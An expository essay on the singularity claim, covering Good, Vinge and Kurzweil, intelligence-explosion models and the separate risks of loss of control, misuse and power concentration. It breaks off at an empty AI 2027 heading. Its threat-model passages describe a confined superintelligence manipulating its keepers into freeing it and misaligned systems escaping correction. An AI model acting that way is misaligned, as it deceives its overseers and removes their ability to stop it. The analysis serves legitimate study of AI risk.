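# The singularity claim in public debate, and how it differs from specific arguments about AI catastrophe

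## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or period, at which technology changes human life so fast and so much that people can no longer predict or direct the change. The singularity claim, as now debated, holds that self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) will bring this about. It would do so through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement raises the ability to make the next one. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would result, with years of progress happening in months or less. It is expected to produce superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

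The word "singularity" was used in mathematics and astrophysics before it was applied to the future of technology. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit. The function y = 1/x has one at x = 0, because y grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero. In astrophysics, the word refers to the centre of a black hole, which lies behind an event horizon that no light can escape. The singularity claim took the idea of rapid growth from mathematics and the idea of being unable to see what lies ahead from black holes. Much of the later confusion comes from writers who meant only one of these ideas.

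### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam gave the matter one sentence, which comes after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". Although von Neumann had helped to found modern computing, the passage does not mention thinking machines.

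The sentence is also Ulam's paraphrase, a fact that later use has obscured. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) presented it as von Neumann's own words, cut the phrase about the mode of human life, and drew from it the idea that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote of acceleration but did not specify a particular curve.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that a machine method of thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, added the idea of runaway improvement. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine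 could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought people would no longer need to work, and that whether they ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he argued, was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The version usually quoted came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that anyone need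 make.

Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that writers frequently omit these words. Kurzweil, for example, opened a section of his 2005 book with Good's passage and put a full stop before the condition.

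The omission makes Good's conditional promise unconditional. It also hides an oddity in his reasoning. He expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so someone would have to build a docile machine before anyone knew how to keep one docile.

Good later changed his mind about where ultraintelligent machines would lead. His paper opened by stating that human survival depends on building one early, which Barrat interprets in light of the dangers of the Cold War. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over. As far as the note shows, he still accepted the mechanism, which does not itself determine whether humans survive.

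The argument in the 1965 passage is weaker than its fame suggests. It gives a reason to think that a better machine is possible, but no reason to expect a particular degree of improvement or a particular timescale. It would fail if each improvement were harder to find than the one before, a gap that later writers have tried to close with formal models. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He was more accurate about the technology, expecting the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading systems.

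### Vinge adds a horizon and a date

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its lasting name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

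Vinge argued for this horizon by analogy. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations far faster still would be as different from us as we are from animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded". Part of his evidence that this point was near was that science fiction writers like himself, whose job was to extrapolate, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

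In its strongest form, the claim that no one can predict what follows the singularity undercuts any confident forecast of that period, whether of catastrophe or paradise. Vinge partly accepted this. He listed human extinction as one possibility, thought it might not be the most frightening one, and ended by suggesting that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

Vinge thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He credited Good with understanding the runaway growth of machine intelligence, but said Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. (This is a little unfair to Good, who had mentioned extermination in his 1959 lecture.) Vinge also included routes to superhuman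 intelligence that don't begin with a machine that thinks for itself. Besides computers, it might come from large networks that "wake up" along with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology.

He was pessimistic about control for two reasons. First, he thought confinement would fail. Someone locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would, over years of their own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. This argument requires an intelligence vastly superior to its keepers. Second, he thought that building in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival. This argument is about incentives, so it applies even to quite ordinary machines whenever safety reduces performance.

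Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The result might look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. So Vinge's account also depends heavily on whether machines can take over design work, even though it includes other routes to the singularity.

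### Kurzweil adds a curve and a happy ending

Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life is irreversibly changed. He expected technology as a whole to drive it, including genetics and nanotechnology, though he thought AI was the most powerful part. He based the claim on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution, and technology as its continuation, advances exponentially because it uses the methods of each stage to create the next. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. If progress runs at 2 times the pace of the year 2000 in the first decade, 4 times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 pace. This matches his often-repeated figure of about 20,000 years of progress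 in the twenty-first century.

An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil acknowledged this, saying that the growth rates stay finite and that the break in history exists only from the viewpoint of people who have not enhanced their minds. His "knee of the curve", where slow growth seems to turn explosive, has a similar weakness, because its position depends on the vertical scale of the graph.

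Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on how much computation he expects money to buy. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. He expects the world to spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing by then, or a billion times a thousand dollars, so each year's production will come to at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That is his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, when he places the Singularity, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's production to be a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

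AI Impacts found no clear reason why the break should come at a billionfold excess rather than at parity, a decade or so earlier. Kurzweil also expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, because understanding of the brain was growing exponentially. AI Impacts objected that this argument makes software progress fast in some sense but does not measure it in years or against hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time. The book describes machines with access to their own source code, improving themselves in a cycle that unaided humans cannot follow, but the 2045 calculation does not depend on that cycle. The arithmetic would be the same if takeoff were slow or never happened, though a fast takeoff in the 2020s would make it irrelevant.

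Kurzweil thought seeing past the singularity was "difficult, although not impossible", whereas Vinge had described it as a wall. Kurzweil's reason was that he expected human brains to merge with nonbiological intelligence, so that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". The next year, in the magazine article *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) promised an end to illness as we know it, hunger, poverty and pollution. The same article contains the sentence "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". He did not prove that things would go well regardless, but he expected constructive uses to dominate and called for more investment in defensive technologies. His case depends mostly on the merger, and someone who doubts it still faces Good's problem of control but can't rely on the condition Good attached.

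Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, again predicts that people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045. The New Republic's review, *The Prophet*, called his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

### The chain of claims

That complaint applies well beyond Kurzweil. Speakers who use the word in public are usually drawing on some part of a chain of five claims:

1. AI automates AI research, taking over work that human researchers now do.
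2. Progress in AI accelerates as a result.
3. Superintelligence follows.
4. The world outside the laboratories changes quickly.
5. People cannot foresee or steer the result.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. Machines might do all the work of AI researchers, but progress might still be slow because experiments need scarce computing power. Progress might speed up for some years and then level off below superintelligence. A laboratory might have a superintelligent system while hospitals, courts and building sites kept changing at their usual pace. Governments that had prepared for very rapid change might still be able to manage it.

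If a person gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how someone can find every step likely and the full story unlikely. The conclusion could still be more probable than the full story, because there are other ways people could lose the ability to steer events. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence alone.

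The writers who made the idea famous emphasized different parts of this chain. Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, spoke of rapid change and an unforeseeable future but did not mention AI. I. J. Good argued from automated design to superintelligence and said little about how the rest of the world would change. Vinge cared most about superintelligence and the failure of foresight. Kurzweil wrote about acceleration and the world it would transform, but he resisted the conclusion that people could not see what was coming.

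Later authors have often treated these ideas as the same. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that Good's intelligence explosion is what Vinge and Kurzweil later called the Singularity. This is useful as a reading guide, but it is wrong to equate the ideas, because Vinge's event could begin with networks or biology and Kurzweil's date depends on the price of computation.

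More cautious authors adopt only one or two links in the argument and don't use the word "singularity". The clearest example is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In February 2026, the report said that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. A reader can accept all of that and still doubt that superintelligence is possible. Company leaders who announced during 2026 that the singularity had begun were using the word differently, for a process they believed they could watch from inside. That use is hard to reconcile with Vinge's wall.

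People can mistakenly treat evidence for one step in the argument as evidence for all of it. A system that writes most of a laboratory's code is relevant to whether AI can automate AI research, but much less relevant to whether superintelligence will follow, and hardly relevant to whether a government could slow the process.

### Loss of control, misuse and power concentration

Unlike the singularity claim, each argument about AI catastrophe concerns a particular way for things to go wrong. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters.

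Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a malfunction, in the same chapter as everyday unreliability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it more strictly as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. One possible cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Operators have not lost control of a misaligned system if they can still switch it off quickly.

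How intelligent such a system must be is an open question. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on factors outside the system, on the ground that researchers understand the roles of its capabilities and propensities too poorly. One of these factors is deployment context, meaning the use operators intend for the system and the environment they put it in. If that emphasis is right, a moderately intelligent system with broad access to important machinery could be more dangerous than a highly intelligent one that is isolated. Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the guards, would then be one of many cases of the problem.

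Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons. Good's condition does not protect against misuse, because the machine may do exactly what its user wants, and a docile system is more useful to an attacker. Misuse also does not require superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Kurzweil made a similar argument in 2006, when he described the published genome of the 1918 influenza virus as a dangerous blueprint. He was worried about what people might do with information, and his worry did not depend on the law of accelerating returns.

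Power concentration occurs when a small group uses an AI advantage to escape the checks that normally limit it. The group might be a company, a government or a faction inside either, and its AI systems might be entirely obedient. The worry appears early in the literature. Vinge records that one of his reviewers thought enhancing individual human minds would create "a rather sinister elite". Bengio and colleagues do not give the subject its own chapter. Their chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, although a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions concentration of power among AI's wider impacts.

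How much doubt about the singularity weakens each of these arguments depends on which steps of the chain the argument needs. Suppose AI progress levels off next year, well short of superintelligence. The case for loss of control would fail if it requires a machine that can outthink everyone. Misuse would still be a danger if it requires only a model that can talk a novice through the hard part of making a weapon, and such a model may already exist. Power concentration depends on a lead over everyone else, which accelerating progress could widen, though a lead might also come from money, chips or law. A danger that exists without an intelligence explosion may still become larger with one, or leave less time to respond.

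## Good's argument tested: when a feedback loop becomes an explosion

Good argued in a single sentence that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers split the argument into premises in *The Singularity* (2010), so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### The argument in three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

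1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises hold, superintelligence will follow. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are far more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. A ban on the research could therefore prevent superintelligence without making any of the premises false.

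Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no computer could do what the brain does. Chalmers answers that both still allow that the brain could be some kind of mechanism, which engineers could copy by other means. John Searle had objected that a system could copy human behaviour without understanding anything. But behaviour is enough for Chalmers's argument, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

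The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. The LessWrong entry *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* suggests that programming may be such a method, since all known software seems improvable. A small improvement is enough at this stage, because AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the best human.

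The third premise contains Good's explosion, and it needs much more support. Chalmers defends it with a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. After 73 such generations, intelligence has grown a thousandfold. Much of the later debate is about how long each generation takes, which the thesis does not determine.

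The paper drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted seven as wholeheartedly sceptical and found that only three of those engaged with the premises in detail. In one of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. For example, gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every generation to improve by at least some fixed minimum. This makes the argument valid but leaves open why each generation should improve by that much.

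### Doubts about sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on that gap in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and asks why growth should then keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that fast early growth doesn't provide it. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026, but United Nations projections show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

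By this standard the evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in design ability explains why Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example shows little about intelligence as such.

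Bostrom offered more detail, suggesting, for instance, that an AI trained on a small database might improve quickly once its developers gave it the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

He also has positive reasons to expect a slowdown, the most important being that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The American drug regulator approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, but they used vastly more labour and capital to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014. Replacing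 human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make.

Research can also be held back by a single step that is hard to speed up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad suggests that mining, factory construction and electricity generation may be such steps. Physics limits hardware too. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and circuits overheat when they draw too much power.

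His last argument is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, its exponential growth would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

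This last argument is weaker than it looks, because whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale. Researchers measure skill at chess and Go in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady climb in Elo is therefore also exponential growth in the odds of winning, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

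Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has grown exponentially or faster in recent years. But Ord warns against treating it as a measure of intelligence. It would go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

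### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

The argument that ideas get harder to find is more serious, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the supply of researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyze this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), supposing that AI takes over all research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement takes more research than the one before.

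In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doublings depend on how quickly the work gets harder:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
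| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Ideas get harder to find in both the fizzle and the explosion. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows down. In the explosion, the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, so progress speeds up. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to 8 months, at which point the model reaches infinity. On the boundary between the two cases, the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, and every doubling takes two months.

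Eth and Davidson express the condition with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. The feedback loop leads to an explosion if r is above 1, a fizzle if r is below 1, and exponential growth if r is exactly 1.

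Each doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each takes about 63 per cent as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

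Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. The research group Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson guess that r is currently between 1 and 4.

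They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Researchers there would have to work around a shortage of computing power for experiments, and they would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of computing. In a footnote, they put the chance of a software explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent if people don't step in to prevent it.

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI used the number of paper authors as its count of researchers, and it measured the efficiency of training systems, whereas the toy model is about the efficiency of running them. Other estimates, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, also fall on both sides of 1. According to the essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect.

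Davidson had earlier estimated r for computer hardware at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson allow that both figures may be somewhat too high. Returns in chipmaking were therefore well above the threshold, even though the research productivity behind Moore's law fell eighteenfold. An explosion can happen while research productivity falls, provided that the improved technology can supply everything the research needs. Better chips could not do this, because chip research also needed people, factories and money. For AI software, the input most likely to run short is computing power.

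### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI research needs thinking and experiments, and experiments need chips. If a million AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, a second million won't help much, though they might help a lot if careful thought can replace some of the experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Here, the elasticity is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their computing per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. Labour and computing are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how useful the other is.

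Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on this number. If the two inputs are substitutes, an explosion requires AI labour to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, much as in Eth and Davidson's model. If they are complements, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

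Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the firms used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing substitutes. But the firms' largest models were also growing, and an experiment close to the frontier needs more computing when the frontier model is bigger. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of frontier experiments also rose.

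Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked better data, so they assumed that every firm's computing for research was always a third of its computing for training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but a different price calculation lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 points to complements, though the margin of error includes 1.

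If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. But in the frontier model, this is a one-off gain that leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

### Better chips and more chips

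A shortage of computing power also matters less if AI can produce more of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a software loop, in which AI improves AI software, a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chip factories. The main delay in the software loop is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. It takes many months to bring new chip technology into factories and produce the new chips in useful numbers, and years to build new factories.

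They expect the loops to start in that order and add to one another. The software loop alone could produce a software intelligence explosion, software and chip technology together could produce an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops could produce a full-stack explosion. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent for the first, 75 per cent for the second and 90 per cent for the third. They therefore think the full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate, though it would also take the longest to start. For the software loop, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

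Davidson and colleagues also estimate that, before reaching physical limits, better software could raise effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude, and better chip technology by another 6. These figures are highly uncertain, but if they are anywhere near right, Thorstad's physical limits would do little to restrain the early part of an explosion.

### Generation times that add up to a finite total

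The delay in each loop determines whether growth can go to infinity. Most models of an explosion treat improvement as continuous. If the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to capability raised to any fixed power above 1, capability goes to infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Real AI development comes in steps, because a new system has to be ready before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for successive generation times, and G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on for the gain in capability in each generation. His theorem is that capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

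- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The sum G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

If the generation times shrink too slowly to have a finite total, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, however large each gain is. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes a fixed limit, however many generations there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many generations fit in before a single date, and together they take capability past every level.

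In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems do the research that keeps doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. These systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before the four-year mark, so 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4. By the end of the fourth year, speed has doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers gives a version in which each machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, so intelligence goes to infinity at the same moment.

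Now suppose that every generation takes two years. After four years there have been two doublings, and computers are four times as fast. If the generation time is fixed, capability is finite on every date, even with larger gains or shorter generations, because only a finite number of generations have happened by then. For example, if each generation takes six months and squares the capability of the one before, starting from 2, capability grows far faster than exponentially. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and reaches about 10⁷⁷ after eight generations, at the end of the fourth year.

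For a singularity to occur, generation times must shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. The condition on gains, that their total must grow without limit, is much easier to meet. McDermott's gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fail it, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy it, even though they eventually fall below any fixed minimum. Chalmers therefore didn't need the minimum step he built into his definitions.

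Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better training methods take months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson had considered whether training runs could keep getting shorter. If the first takes two months and each one after that takes three-quarters as long as the last, any number of them will fit into eight months. But developers would then have to use part of each software gain to shorten the next run, leaving less for improving the model.

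If generation times reach a minimum, and each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, Ord expects an explosion to start at the human pace of growth, accelerate as automation shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. He considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the normal case when feedback comes in steps. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil doubted that growth could become infinite because it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

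Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can't settle the question. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite on every date, though the early figures might look like the start of a singularity. Thorstad was right that one moment in the history of computing can't establish endless acceleration, and for the same reason a few slow years couldn't rule it out.

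### Why likely steps can make an unlikely chain

The full singularity claim requires all five steps in the chain to hold, not just accelerating software. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, as in the earlier illustration, the whole claim has about a 33 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, which many people would still call "likely", the chance falls to about 17 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if people estimate each step without assuming the earlier ones, because this treats the steps as independent when several of them share causes. For example, if software research responds well to extra AI labour, acceleration and superintelligence both become more likely.

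Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the world is favourable to an explosion, and that each of the five steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening in a favourable world, compared with only 35 per cent in an unfavourable one. Each step on its own then has an 80 per cent chance, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. If the steps were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.80⁵, or about 33 per cent. Here it is 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or about 58 per cent. After the first four steps had happened, the chance of the fifth would be about 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how far a shared cause can weaken the objection.

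The objection is stronger against the later steps. The returns to software research have little bearing on how quickly hospitals adopt new treatments or whether governments can agree on a limit. One step can also make a later step less likely. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Acceleration would then make superintelligence less likely, or at least later.

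Having several routes to the same result also raises its probability less when the same problems could block more than one of them. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the chip technology loop about 65 per cent. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one loop would succeed would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or 82.5 per cent. Their figure for the two loops together is about 75 per cent, which makes sense if some of the same unexpected problems would weaken both.

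### Years of progress in months

An explosion could transform the world without going to infinity. Chalmers reserves infinite speed and intelligence for a "very strict sense" of the word "singularity". He uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite in reality. When a model contains a singularity, he takes it as a sign that some factor missing from the model will become dominant before that date.

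In practice, it matters more how many years of ordinary progress could fit into a few months. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. They measure progress at its recent pace, which combines the gains from better software and more computing. Neither outcome requires generation times to approach zero.

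Rapid progress may not require continuing acceleration. In the example with r = 0.7, where every doubling takes longer than the last, AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the recent yearly improvement from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The thirtyfold improvement would come when AI could already do all the work of AI research.

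Ord ends with a simpler case in which AI makes research ten times faster and the curve otherwise keeps its shape, so every year brings a decade of progress. In Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, a tenth of the work can't be sped up, which also limits the gain to at most tenfold. A bottleneck that severe would rule out a singularity, but governments could still have only one year to respond to changes they had expected to take ten.

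## AI 2027: the claim told as a dated scenario

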